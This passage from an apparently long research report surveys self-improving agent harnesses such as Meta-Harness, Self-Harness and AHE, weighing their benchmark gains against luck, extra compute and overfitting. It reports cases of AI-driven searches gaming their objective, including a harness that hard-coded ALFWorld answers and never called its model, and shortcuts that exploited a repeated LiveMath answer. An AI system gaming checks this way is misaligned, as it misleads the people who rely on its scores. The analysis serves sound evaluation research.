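Other successors of the DGM leave the improvement procedure fixed and try to get more improvement from each edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents by the success of all their descendants, because a mediocre agent may have excellent children. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this way of choosing parents but changes what the agent sees when it edits itself. In the DGM and HGM, an edit starts from one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) can also show the agent its own attempts at two different tasks, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the family tree. In the second case, the agent has to work out what the other agent did differently and build that into its own code, rather than copy the other agent's code.

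Comparing failures can help an agent find the faulty part of a harness. Suppose a harness has 100 parts, each task relies on ten of them, and one part is faulty. After one failure, any of the ten parts that task used could be at fault. If a second task fails for the same reason, the fault must be in a part that both tasks use, and on average there are fewer than two of those. The comparison doesn't help if the failures have different causes, and the agent cannot know in advance whether they do.

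Liu and colleagues gave HGM and MGM the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same budget of 200 test runs and 24 edits.

| Tasks | Initial harness | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60-task subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60-task subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

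The last two rows are the most informative because those tasks played no part in the search. HGM's large gain on Polyglot hardly transferred to them, while MGM's transferred to a useful extent. On the SWE-bench subset, MGM led HGM by only three tasks. The ablations are another reason for caution. Without comparisons between branches, MGM scored 74.6% on Polyglot, less than HGM, even though it still had one kind of comparison that HGM lacks. Chance may explain a difference of that size, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not repeat the search many times because of the cost.

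The model in these tests started out solving a larger share of its SWE-bench subset than the DGM's best agent did at the end of its run. Self-modification then added 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for the DGM. There may be less to fix in a harness when the model is better, though the tasks and starting harnesses were not identical.

### Whether the gains compound

If a better agent also makes better edits, each improvement could speed up the next. Showing this would require evidence that the gain per edit, or per unit of computation, grows. A rising score is not enough, because an improver that never changes can also produce one.

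The Hyperagents experiments come closest to a direct test. Zhang and colleagues ran the complete system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, with the meta agent free to change. It reached a median of 0.640 when it started from transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from the original agent, a difference that is not statistically significant. Experience from earlier runs gave the transferred agents a head start, but the runs from the original agent nearly caught up. The transferred agents had already reached 0.630 in the earlier test, with a quarter of the iterations and a fixed meta agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains can accumulate from one run to the next, but say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

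Benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting accelerating improvement because scores cannot exceed 100%. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) states a theorem that if quality has a maximum, all future gains together cannot exceed the distance to it, so gains must eventually shrink towards zero. For example, an agent that starts at 50% and gains 10 points in the first round, then 8, then 6.4 and so on, approaches 100% as its gains shrink. Slowing progress on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the agent has run out of ways to improve.

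Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also assume that each frozen model has a best achievable quality, whatever harness surrounds it. Under this assumption, rewriting the harness can bring the agent closer to that limit but never past it. The pace of improvement is less predictable. Gains should tail off if the set of changes the agent can make stays fixed, but a new tool can enlarge that set. For example, an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation can check repairs that it could not check before, and its progress may jump. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that safety reviews triggered mainly by new training can miss gains from a rewritten harness.

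Pooling agents doesn't raise the limit on performance either. Choosing the best of several results can do no better than the best agent could. A vote can do better, but shared errors limit it, as they do with repeated calls to one model. In tests with 30 agents from one model family, most agents failed on 23 of 55 tasks, so a majority vote would have failed on all 23. An archive of variants of one frozen model may have the same weakness.

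The evidence on slowing gains has limited relevance to harnesses that improve themselves. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues let two Claude models revise their own solutions to the 55 software tasks over four rounds. The average gain per round fell from 9.7 to 3.3 percentage points for the weaker model and from 15.6 to 2.9 for the stronger one, partly because tasks already solved could contribute no further gains. The models worked inside an unchanged harness, which the definition above classes as retrying, so the test shows that retries have diminishing returns but doesn't show whether changes to a harness do. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code also shrank from commit to commit, but the same happened in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before such tools existed.

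How much freedom helps may depend on the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This worked better than procedures designed in advance when the model was strong, but worse when it was medium. Models have improved a lot since the DGM's experiments, so failures of self-modification with 2024 models are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

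The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu and others, 2026), posted at the end of September, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It finds no study that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. The main obstacles it identifies are poor feedback, changes that interfere with one another and a lack of independent validation.

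Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that would separate some of the explanations. One frozen model would work through the same tasks in four harnesses. The first would have no tools, the second could run tests, the third could also search code, and the fourth could write tools during the run and keep them. Every round would continue even after a success, and the researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. If that share stayed the same in all four harnesses, the added tools would not have extended what the model can do. If it kept rising during the run only in the harness that keeps its own tools, self-modification would be enlarging the set of tasks a frozen model can solve.

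## How an agent searches for a better harness

Since early 2026, several groups have tried to make searches like the Darwin Gödel Machine's more efficient. Their systems differ mainly in how much the proposer can learn from earlier attempts and which changes the system keeps.

### The objective and the loop

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) defines the best harness for a frozen model as the harness *H* that maximizes the expected reward E[*r*(*τ*, *x*)]. Here *x* is a task drawn at random from the work the agent will face, and *τ* is the trajectory the model produces when it runs in *H* on that task. A scoring function assigns the reward *r*(*τ*, *x*), for instance 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The expectation is an average over tasks and over the randomness in the model's output.

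This objective ignores cost, so a harness could score well by attempting every task ten times. Shah and Kathrotia therefore add two conditions. The expected number of tokens per task must stay within a budget, and the new harness must pass an acceptance gate. The gate requires that the changed code runs during testing and that the new harness does no worse than the original on separate validation tasks. *HarnessPro* (2026) instead makes cost an objective. It runs each candidate several times on every task and records whether each run passed, what it cost and how long it took.

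A search can only estimate a harness's expected reward, because it runs only a sample of tasks. If a harness would solve 40% of all tasks, its score on a random sample of 40 will typically be off by about eight percentage points (the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 40), or 0.077). A search that tries dozens of harnesses and keeps the highest scorer will therefore tend to pick one whose score was partly due to luck.

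The search itself is a loop with four stages, in Shah and Kathrotia's description:

1. **Diagnosis.** The system runs the current harness on development tasks and looks for failures that share a cause.
2. **Proposal.** A model writes a change that addresses the cause. This may be an edit to one part of the code or a small function that the harness calls at a fixed point, such as just before the agent stops.
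3. **Test.** The evaluator, which the proposer must not be able to edit, runs the changed harness on development and validation tasks.
4. **Adoption.** The system merges the change into the harness, saves it in an archive for later searches, or applies it only to the kinds of task where it helps.

Diagnosis is difficult because a failure may be due to the harness, the model or chance. Shah and Kathrotia suggest comparing the model's reasoning with what happened next. Suppose the web shop agent states at turn 30 that billing is off limits, but edits the billing module at turn 95, after two compactions. The model understood the rule, so the harness must have lost it. If the agent instead has all the relevant code in its context on every attempt and still misunderstands how the database locks tables, the failure comes from the model. The system should then propose no harness changes, because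 the problem is a gap in the model's knowledge and searching over harnesses would waste computation.

A single failed run is weak evidence, since it may reflect only a mistyped command. Shah and Kathrotia report that systems that learn from one run at a time add rules against failures that never happened, and the instruction file grows without improving. More reliable methods group failures that produce the same error, or compare a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task. Another method traces the final error back to the first turn that wrote or misread the faulty value.

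### Meta-Harness: a proposer that can read everything

Earlier systems for improving prompts and programs gave the proposer between 100 and 30,000 tokens of feedback per step, often only scores or a short critique. Lee and colleagues argue that this is too little for improving harnesses. A decision about what to store at turn 5 may cause a failure at turn 60, and a score doesn't reveal the connection.

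Meta-Harness therefore keeps everything. The proposer is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and each harness is a single Python program. One iteration works as follows:

1. The proposer looks through a folder that contains the source code, scores and trajectories of every earlier harness.
2. It forms a hypothesis about what went wrong and writes one or more new harnesses, which may be small edits or complete rewrites.
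3. A quick check discards programs that don't run.
4. The evaluator runs the remaining ones on the search set, the tasks reserved for the search, and saves their code, scores and trajectories in new folders.

A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations and takes a few hours. At the end, Lee and colleagues test the harnesses with the best trade-offs between accuracy and context length, and never show the proposer the results.

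Evaluating one harness can produce 10 million tokens of logs, ten times the largest context windows of late 2026, and each new candidate adds to the history. The history is therefore kept in external files, and the proposer searches them and opens only the ones it needs, much as a Recursive Language Model reads a long input. In the search on Terminal-Bench 2, the proposer read a median of 82 files per iteration, about 41% of them code and 40% trajectories, and consulted more than 20 earlier candidates each time.

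In Meta-Harness, the proposer can build on any earlier harness or combine several, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine has a rule for choosing a parent. *HarnessFlow* (2026) uses a tree search, rather than the proposer, to choose which earlier harness to refine. Lee and colleagues defend the simpler design of Meta-Harness by arguing that it will improve as coding agents do. People still have a good deal of influence because they write the proposer's instructions. Lee and colleagues found that revising these instructions affected the search more than changing the number of iterations or candidates.

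### Scores, summaries and full trajectories

To find out how much the full history matters, Lee and colleagues ran the search on text classification with three levels of access to it. The proposer could always read the code and scores of earlier harnesses. At the second level it also received model-written summaries, and at the third it could read the trajectories themselves.

| What the proposer could read | Median accuracy of its harnesses | Best accuracy | Harnesses that beat a prompt without examples |
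|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Code, scores and trajectories | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

The median harness from the full version beat the best harness from either of the others. Summaries added almost nothing. As in compaction, a model has to decide which details to keep before anyone knows which will matter.

A history without trajectories may have been useless. When Lee and colleagues generated candidates independently, with no history, the best one scored 44.2%, slightly more than the best from the proposer that saw only code and scores. The two strongest competing search methods, OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover, reached 43.3% and 45.6%.

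These accuracies were measured on the search set, so luck in selection inflates the best ones. The test covers one kind of task. The comparison gave each method the same number of evaluations but not the same number of proposer tokens, and a proposer that reads full trajectories uses far more computation per step. Still, a 15-point difference in the median is too large to dismiss, and a lucky candidate affects the median much less than the maximum.

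### What Meta-Harness found

**Text classification.** The frozen model, gpt-oss-120b, receives labelled examples one at a time and then labels new ones. The labels are criminal charges, diseases or the starting materials of a chemical reaction, with up to 215 possible labels. The harness determines which past examples go into the prompt.

The selected harness scored 48.6% on test examples, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best harness designed by people. It added about 11,400 tokens of context per question, while ACE added 50,800. Most of the improvement came from the legal task, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. The selected harness did slightly worse than ACE on the chemistry task. On nine other datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

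The prompt lists every possible label, then shows the past example for each label that is most similar to the new case. It ends with pairs of very similar examples that have different labels, to show the model where one category stops and the next begins.

The search also found a harness that uses much less context by choosing better examples, with no change to the model. The model makes a first guess from the five most similar examples. The harness then retrieves five more that support the guess and five that contradict it, and prompts the model to reconsider. This harness scored 40.1%, about the same as ACE, with 5,400 characters of added context, or roughly 1,400 tokens.

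For mathematics, the harness could look up solved problems in a collection of more than 500,000 and show some of them to the model. The search produced 109 candidates in 40 iterations. The selected harness sorts problems into geometry, combinatorics, number theory and everything else, and retrieves examples differently for each. For combinatorics it fetches 20 matches, removes near-duplicates and keeps three, taking difficulty into account. For geometry it uses two plain text matches and one hard reference problem.

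On 200 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the harness raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points, from 34.1% to 38.8%. Four of the five models had played no part in the search for the harness, so it works for more than one model. Ordinary keyword search reached 37.5%, so the automated search for a harness added only 1.3 points over a standard method. The other 3.4 points came from looking things up at all.

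Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks. Meta-Harness started from two open harnesses. The better one, Terminus-KIRA, solved 74.7% of the tasks with Opus 4.6 and 33.7% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The new harness solved 76.4% with Opus and 37.6% with Haiku. The Haiku score was higher than that of any other Haiku 4.5 agent on the public leaderboard, but another agent with Opus 4.6 had a reported score of 81.8%.

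The evidence for improvement is weakest here because the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues checked the code for leaked task details, and they note that people who build harnesses for this benchmark also tune them on it. But the gain with Opus was fewer than two tasks, and they did not test the harness on new tasks.

The search log is more informative than the score. The starting harness scored 64.4% in this run. The first two candidates each combined a plausible bug fix with new instructions to clean up files, and scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer noticed that the two had only some changes in common and suspected one of these, the cleanup instructions, which had led the agent to delete files it still needed. It removed the instructions, kept the fixes and got 63.3%. Three more candidates also scored below the starting harness.

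The first six candidates had all altered the agent's control flow, its instructions or the processing of its results, so for the seventh the proposer only added information. Before the first model call, the harness runs one command that lists the working folder, installed programming languages, package managers and available memory, and adds the output to the prompt. This saves the agent two to four turns of exploring its environment. The change took about 80 lines of code and produced the best candidate of the run.

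Differences of a few points on such a small benchmark may be due to chance, so some of the regressions the proposer explained may have been noise. Its method was still sound. Having the code and trajectories of both failures allowed it to isolate one of two changes that had occurred together.

Lee and colleagues expect searches over code to resist overfitting, since coding models tend to write coherent programs and a reader can spot a hard-coded answer. Such searches have not always resisted it. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Meta-Harness with a very small model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The harness grew from 66 to 503 lines and solved every task in the search set without calling the model once. It contained a table of 47 objects and their likely locations, plus fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning. This hard-coding was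 easy to see, but the harness still received a perfect score under the search objective.

### Self-Harness: the same model proposes the edits

In most of these searches, a strong coding model improves the harness of a weaker one. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model that runs in the harness also diagnoses the failures and writes the edits.

Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments that separately varied the proposer, which writes updates to skills and prompts, and the task model, which uses them. Above about 32 billion parameters, larger proposers wrote hardly any better updates, probably because explaining a batch of failures is easier than solving the tasks. The benefit depended more on the task model. Models of intermediate strength gained most, while very weak models couldn't follow the new instructions and the strongest gained mainly on long and complex problems.

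Self-Harness starts with a short system prompt and basic file and shell tools. It groups failed runs by how they failed the test, which agent behaviour led to the failure, and how that behaviour contributed. Two runs that time out go into different groups if the agent was downloading a huge file in one and repeating a command in the other. The model is then given a description of each group, some successful behaviour to preserve, and a record of earlier edits. It proposes several small changes, each addressing a different cause.

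The system counts the tasks solved before and after each change on two sets, one whose failures the model saw and one the model never saw. It keeps the change if neither count falls and at least one rises. It therefore rejects a change that raises the first count by six but lowers the second by one, though it may keep a change that adds only one solved task in total. The system then merges all the changes it kept and starts the next round.

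The rule is less strict than it looks, because an edit with no effect still passes about a quarter of the time. Chance is as likely to raise each number as to lower it, and the pass rate may be somewhat higher because one of the numbers may stay the same. More repetitions help keep out harmful edits but hardly change that rate. Each edit is also tested separately, so two edits that work alone may conflict after the merge.

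Zhang and colleagues ran the loop with three open models on Terminal-Bench 2, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, where the agent does errands across simulated apps such as a payment service. Scores rose for every model on every benchmark. The table shows the pass rates on the second set of tasks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 (21 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (33 tasks) | AppWorld (90 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
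| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Zhang and colleagues call these tasks held out but used them to help decide which edits to keep, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. With two attempts per task, GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench is one extra success in 66 attempts. The gains on AppWorld for GLM-5 and Qwen are far too large to be luck.

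The accepted edits fit each model's habits:

- MiniMax often ended a task without producing the required file. Its new harness tells it to create a first version early and improve it later. After 50 tool messages, the harness also warns the model that it seems stuck, and asks it to summarize the evidence and take the smallest remaining step.
- Qwen tended to repeat failed commands, and in one run it deleted the script it was supposed to deliver. Its new instructions forbid retrying an identical command and allow at most three steps of exploration in a row. When a tool call fails, a piece of code inserts a reminder to create the missing file.
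- GLM-5 lost its settings between shell commands, so it now stores them where later commands can find them. On AppWorld it had read only the first page of a list of payments. The edited harness makes it read every page before changing anything, and in one task it then correctly updated all 12 records.

Other searches find similar repairs. Shah and Kathrotia list checks before the agent may stop, recovery from turns in which the model took no action, ways to break loops, settings that persist between commands, and screenshots that confirm a click had an effect. Few of these repairs manage the context window directly. The repairs save space mainly by preventing useless turns, so Self-Harness is better evidence that agents can improve their harnesses than that they can overcome the limits of the context window.

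Self-Harness succeeded with condensed descriptions of failures, which also seems to conflict with Meta-Harness, where summaries did not help. The summaries in Self-Harness may be better because they combine many runs and tie each failure to a test result. Zhang and colleagues did not try giving their proposer raw trajectories, which might have worked even better.

### Whether the gains come from managing context

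*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind Meta-Harness, claims that its gains come mainly from better use of the context. It treats the harness as text added to the task prompt. This text describes a team of agents in four parts: their roles, their instructions, the "contracts" that specify what each must report, and the "hops" that determine who works when.

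In the RHI method, an agent does the task with the current harness, and a judge model compares the result with the previous one. Another model then revises the harness based on the history of wins and losses, without seeing the judge's criteria. Each revision needs only one new run and one comparison.

A model invented the 30 test tasks from job advertisements. They are machine-learning projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, with a harness revised twice, beat the same model at maximum effort on 20 of the 30. Claude Opus 4.8 with a twice-revised harness also beat the same model at maximum effort, and cost 23% less. It cost 60% less than "ultracode", a setting in which Claude can start subagents through a built-in workflow.

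Lee, Xu and colleagues give three reasons for crediting context management:

- For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, results improved from one revision to the next while the amount of text the model wrote hardly changed. The evidence for Opus 4.7 was inconclusive.
- The agents read and wrote about a third less cached text than at maximum effort, as they would if each received only what it needed.
- The contracts became the most specific to each task and settled down soonest.

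Contracts could help when subagents leave out information the parent didn't ask for. In the web shop example, a contract requiring every subagent to list the tables its module locks would have revealed the cause of the slow checkout.

The claim is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the cause, because none kept the contracts fixed while changing the other parts. Lee, Xu and colleagues prompted the revising model to concentrate on contracts and hops, and they acknowledge that task-specific changes to these are therefore unsurprising. A drop in cached text could also mean that the agents took fewer turns. Judge models with the same criteria supplied both the feedback and the final verdicts, so the revisions may partly have tailored the harness to such judges.

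The savings also look smaller when the search is included. The cost figures cover only the last run, which for Opus 4.8 cost 69% more than the plain model at the same effort. Reaching the second revision takes two earlier runs of the same task. If those cost about as much as the last one, the three together cost more than one ultracode run. RHI revises and judges each harness on a single task, so it resembles a well-organized series of retries. It would count as self-improvement under this report's definition only if the harness then helped with later tasks.

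### One search, edit by edit

Shah and Kathrotia's own experiment is small, but it shows what each edit contributed. They used 60 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. They divided the 40 reports about SymPy, a mathematics library, into 12 for development, 8 for validation and 20 for the final test. They used the other 20, about the web framework Django, only for testing.

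The starting harness, or seed, has 142 lines of Python in four files, one each for context, control, actions and verification. It keeps every tool result in full, stops after 12 turns and lets the agent finish at any point. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did the tasks, and the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon proposed changes to the harness. Afterwards, Shah and Kathrotia ran the finished harnesses with Gemini 4 Argon without further tuning.

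| Method | Solved by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tokens per task | Solved by Gemini 4 Argon | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2 of 40 | 114,800 | 4 of 40 | 140,400 |
| Best of three attempts with the seed | 2 of 40 | 237,600 | not tested | not tested |
| Seed with written rules | 1 of 40 | 60,500 | 6 of 40 | 143,900 |
| Unrestricted rewrite | 17 of 40 | 451,600 | 12 of 40 | 284,700 |
| Edits to one module at a time | 16 of 40 | 46,700 | 15 of 40 | 64,800 |

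The seed solved only 5% of the tasks. In most runs, the agent spent all 12 turns rereading large files that filled its context. In most of the others, it declared itself finished without changing anything. Extra attempts didn't help because the context filled up the same way each time.

Written rules didn't help either. The first rule was never to finish with an empty or untested change, but nothing in the code enforced it. On the Django tasks, the share of runs that ended without a tested change rose from 15% to 30%. In Self-Harness, by contrast, many of the successful edits were plain instructions. Each had passed a test before adoption, and they addressed habits the model could change, whereas an instruction cannot shorten a tool result already in the context.

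The modular search then worked on the four files one at a time. It accepted a change only if the new code ran, the validation score did not fall, and tasks used fewer than 110,000 tokens on average.

1. **Context: accepted.** The new code shortens any tool result more than two turns old to its beginning and end. It also adds a line that tells the model how many turns it has used and what it has edited. Accuracy on the development and validation tasks rose fivefold, and token use fell.
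2. **Actions: accepted.** The agent now sees part of a file at a time, and long command output is cut. The command for finishing fails if the agent has changed nothing.
3. **Control: rejected.** The proposer raised the limit from 12 turns to 18. The development score jumped, but the validation score fell and the token use exceeded the budget.
4. **Verification: accepted.** The agent can finish only if it has changed something, the edited files compile and a test has succeeded since the last edit.

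The resulting harness solved 40% of the test tasks with less than half the tokens the seed used. The unrestricted rewrite changed all four files at once, with no validation or budget. It raised the turn limit to 28 and left recent results uncompacted, and one of its runs used more than 2.8 million tokens. The rewrite solved one more task than the modular version at almost ten times the cost.

The rewrite's success suggests that extra turns were not a bad idea in themselves. With only eight validation tasks, one failure lowers the score by 12.5 points, so the gate may have rejected the third edit partly by chance, though the token budget would have excluded it anyway. The modular search had 100 trial runs and the rewrite had 24, so the experiment doesn't show that editing one module at a time made the difference.

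A better reason for modular edits comes from a study described by Shah and Kathrotia, in which changing all modules together left a harness performing worse on new terminal tasks than it did before the changes. Changes made together may interfere with each other, as when a new filter for tool output removes the error message that a new check relies on.

The improvement over the seed is clearly real. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 17% for 2 successes in 40, and about 26% to 55% for 16 in 40. The difference between 16 and 17 is not meaningful, and the lead of 15 to 12 with Argon could easily be chance. The difference in tokens is much more reliable. The modular harness also carried over to a second model and an unfamiliar code base, which suggests that the edits fixed general faults.

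The seed was a very poor starting point, however. In the CliffCompaction study, an open model solved more than 70% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, so much of the improvement here may be catching up with ordinary harnesses. The seed's runs also stayed far below the limit of the model's window. A run of 12 turns that uses 114,800 tokens averages fewer than 10,000 per call, and Gemini models usually accept a million. The agent failed because large files crowded its context and used up its few turns. The search therefore made better use of a small part of the window.

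## Better harness or more attempts: testing the gains

A search for a better harness runs the agent on the same tasks many times. If the score rises, the new harness may be better, but it may also contain answers to those tasks or use more compute on each. Here, a real harness improvement is one that raises first-attempt success on held-out tasks by more than a baseline given the same compute does.

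First-attempt success, or pass@1, is the average share of tasks that the agent solves in a single try. Pass@5 is the share that it solves at least once in five tries, and it can be far higher. An agent with a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6^5) of succeeding at least once in five. The extra successes are useful only if something can identify the attempt that worked.

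### A seven-point gain on Terminal-Bench

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, reported a gain in first-attempt success. Their system, AHE, starts from a harness whose only tool runs shell commands. One model, GPT-5.4, does the tasks, analyses the trajectories and edits the harness. A round works as follows:

1. The agent attempts all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 twice.
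2. The system compares the results with the predictions recorded for the previous round's edits, and reverts edits that didn't work.
3. An analysing agent writes a report on each task and an overview of them all.
4. An editing agent changes the harness. For each edit it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.

The editing agent can write only to the harness folder, so it cannot disable the tests, switch to another model or raise the reasoning budget.

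Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised first-attempt success from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex. Lin, Liu and colleagues then added the new parts to the starting harness one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Stored lessons raised the score by 5.6 points, new tools by 3.3 and middleware (code that runs around the model's calls, for instance to force a final check) by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to more than the full harness gained, partly because several parts made the agent repeat the same final checks.

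The predictions show how well the editing agent understood its own changes. It correctly predicted about half of the tasks that started to pass, roughly five times as many as random guessing would. It correctly predicted only 11% of the tasks that started to fail, about twice the random rate.

The finished harness also raised the scores of models from three other developers by 5.1 to 10.1 points, so its benefit isn't limited to GPT-5.4. But those models were tested on the same 89 tasks, and a stored lesson about a task can help any model that attempts it. On SWE-bench Verified, which is a better test because it played no part in the search, the score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks out of 500, while token use fell by 12%.

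By the end of the search, the agent had attempted each Terminal-Bench task 20 times, and the system had kept the harness that scored highest on those tasks. Lin, Liu and colleagues did not test what the starting harness could do with 20 attempts.

### The same budget without a search

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this kind of comparison with a smaller budget. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks, and spent five attempts per task in four ways:

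- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the starting harness and picks one.
- Sequential refinement keeps the starting harness but gives each attempt a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution runs AHE for five rounds and produces one harness for all the tasks.
- Harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task after every attempt.

The table shows averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with and without access to the tasks' unit tests.

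| Method | Without tests: pass@1 | With tests: reported pass@1 | With tests: pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | not reported |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, the model had to judge its own work. Choosing among five attempts this way still gained about four points, but harness evolution left the average score slightly below the starting harness's. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. An editing agent that cannot tell which runs succeeded may well change parts of the harness that already worked. *TTHE* (Nie et al., 2026), which presents a method for rewriting the harness at run time without tests, also identifies the reliability of the signals used in place of tests as a central difficulty.

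With tests, the reported first-attempt scores are 82.0% for parallel sampling and 69.7% for harness evolution, but this comparison is misleading. Parallel sampling returned any attempt that passed the tests, so it succeeded whenever at least one of its five attempts was correct. Its "pass@1" is therefore a pass@5, which is why the table gives 82.0% twice. An attempt picked at random would have succeeded about as often as the starting harness, which scores 67.6%.

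When both methods are scored on tasks solved at least once in five attempts, parallel sampling reached 82.0% and harness evolution 79.0%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 74.1% with parallel sampling and 64.6% with harness evolution. Opus 4.6's scores with the two methods were within two points of each other, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better with harness evolution. On true first attempts, harness evolution gained about two points over the starting harness. That gain is within the noise, since GPT-5.4 mini's score with the unchanged starting harness differed by 2.5 points between the two sets of runs.

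The comparison also leaves out the main advantage of a better harness, which is that people can reuse it. A developer runs the search once, whereas parallel sampling needs five attempts at every new task and a way to choose among them. If the evolved harness is reusable, it should improve results on new tasks.

### Tasks outside the search

Wang and colleagues therefore ran harness evolution on 45 of the tasks, used 10 more to select a harness and tested it on the remaining 34. Average first-attempt success was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

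Doubling the budget to ten rounds didn't help. With ten rounds and Opus 4.6, harness evolution raised first-attempt success from 68.5% to 73.6% when the search and the test used the same tasks, but on held-out tasks success went from 63.3% to 63.0%.

This is good evidence against a large general gain, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Two runs of 34 tasks with three models make 204 attempts, so each average has a standard error of up to about 3.4 points, and the test could miss a gain of that size. Wang and colleagues also switched off the part of AHE that gathers skills from outside sources, and ran one attempt per task in each round instead of two. Their result doesn't contradict the 77.0% that Lin, Liu and colleagues measured on the tasks used in their search, but it lowers the chance that the whole gain would carry over to new tasks.

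Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to task-specific shortcuts. Their examples, such as which version of a program to install for one task, come from harness scaling. But many of the edits they describe for harness evolution are quite general, including reminders to produce the required file early and checks that stop the agent from finishing without it. They also suggest that Terminal-Bench may not be very sensitive to the harness, because a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that improve harnesses, makes it a basic requirement that scores respond to changes in the harness and not mainly reflect the strength of the model.

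### Splitting a gain into its sources

Ding and colleagues, who found the household-task harness that never called its model, developed Harness-Delta Attribution, a method for measuring how much of a gain comes from shortcuts. It builds two more harnesses for comparison. One is the starting harness, given as much computation as the evolved one uses, for instance as extra attempts. The other is the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts disabled.

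Suppose the starting harness scores 50% and the evolved one 80%. If the starting harness reaches 56% with extra computation, six of the 30 points come from computation. If the evolved harness drops to 65% without its shortcuts, 15 points come from overfitting. A better design accounts for at most the remaining nine points, since some shortcuts may have gone undetected.

Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. The shares varied greatly between benchmarks. On LiveMath, a set of mathematics questions, the same answer choice was often correct, and searches found this shortcut. AHE with Claude Opus 4.8 gained 48.6 points there, but the entire gain disappeared once such shortcuts were removed. On CREATE, which rewards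 a large and varied pool of ideas, much of the gain came from extra computation.

Results on SWE-bench Verified looked much better, with little sign of overfitting or extra computation in most cases. Yet two harnesses did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks, even though neither problem was detected in their gains on the search tasks. A held-out test is therefore still necessary when an analysis of the search score finds no problems. Validation scores were also not enough to prevent overfitting, although many searches, including the Self-Harness system of Zhang and colleagues, use them to decide which edits to keep.

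### Limits on edits

Overfitting is an old problem in machine learning, and researchers usually treat it with regularization, which makes a complicated solution harder to choose unless it clearly helps. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, apply the same idea to harnesses. Their search can still edit any part of the code, but under several limits:

- The number of separate edits allowed in one proposal shrinks as the search goes on. If it starts at five and ends at one, it is three at the halfway point. Smaller proposals are less able to fit quirks of the tasks, and it is easier to see which edit helped.
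- A critic model reads each proposal before any test and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details of the benchmark.
- The researchers first run the unchanged harness several times to measure how much its score varies by chance. The search rejects any candidate that falls below the best score so far by more than this amount.
- A candidate that uses more tokens has to earn them. The allowed increase grows with the improvement in score.
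- If changes to a component bring no gain over several rounds, the system marks it for removal.

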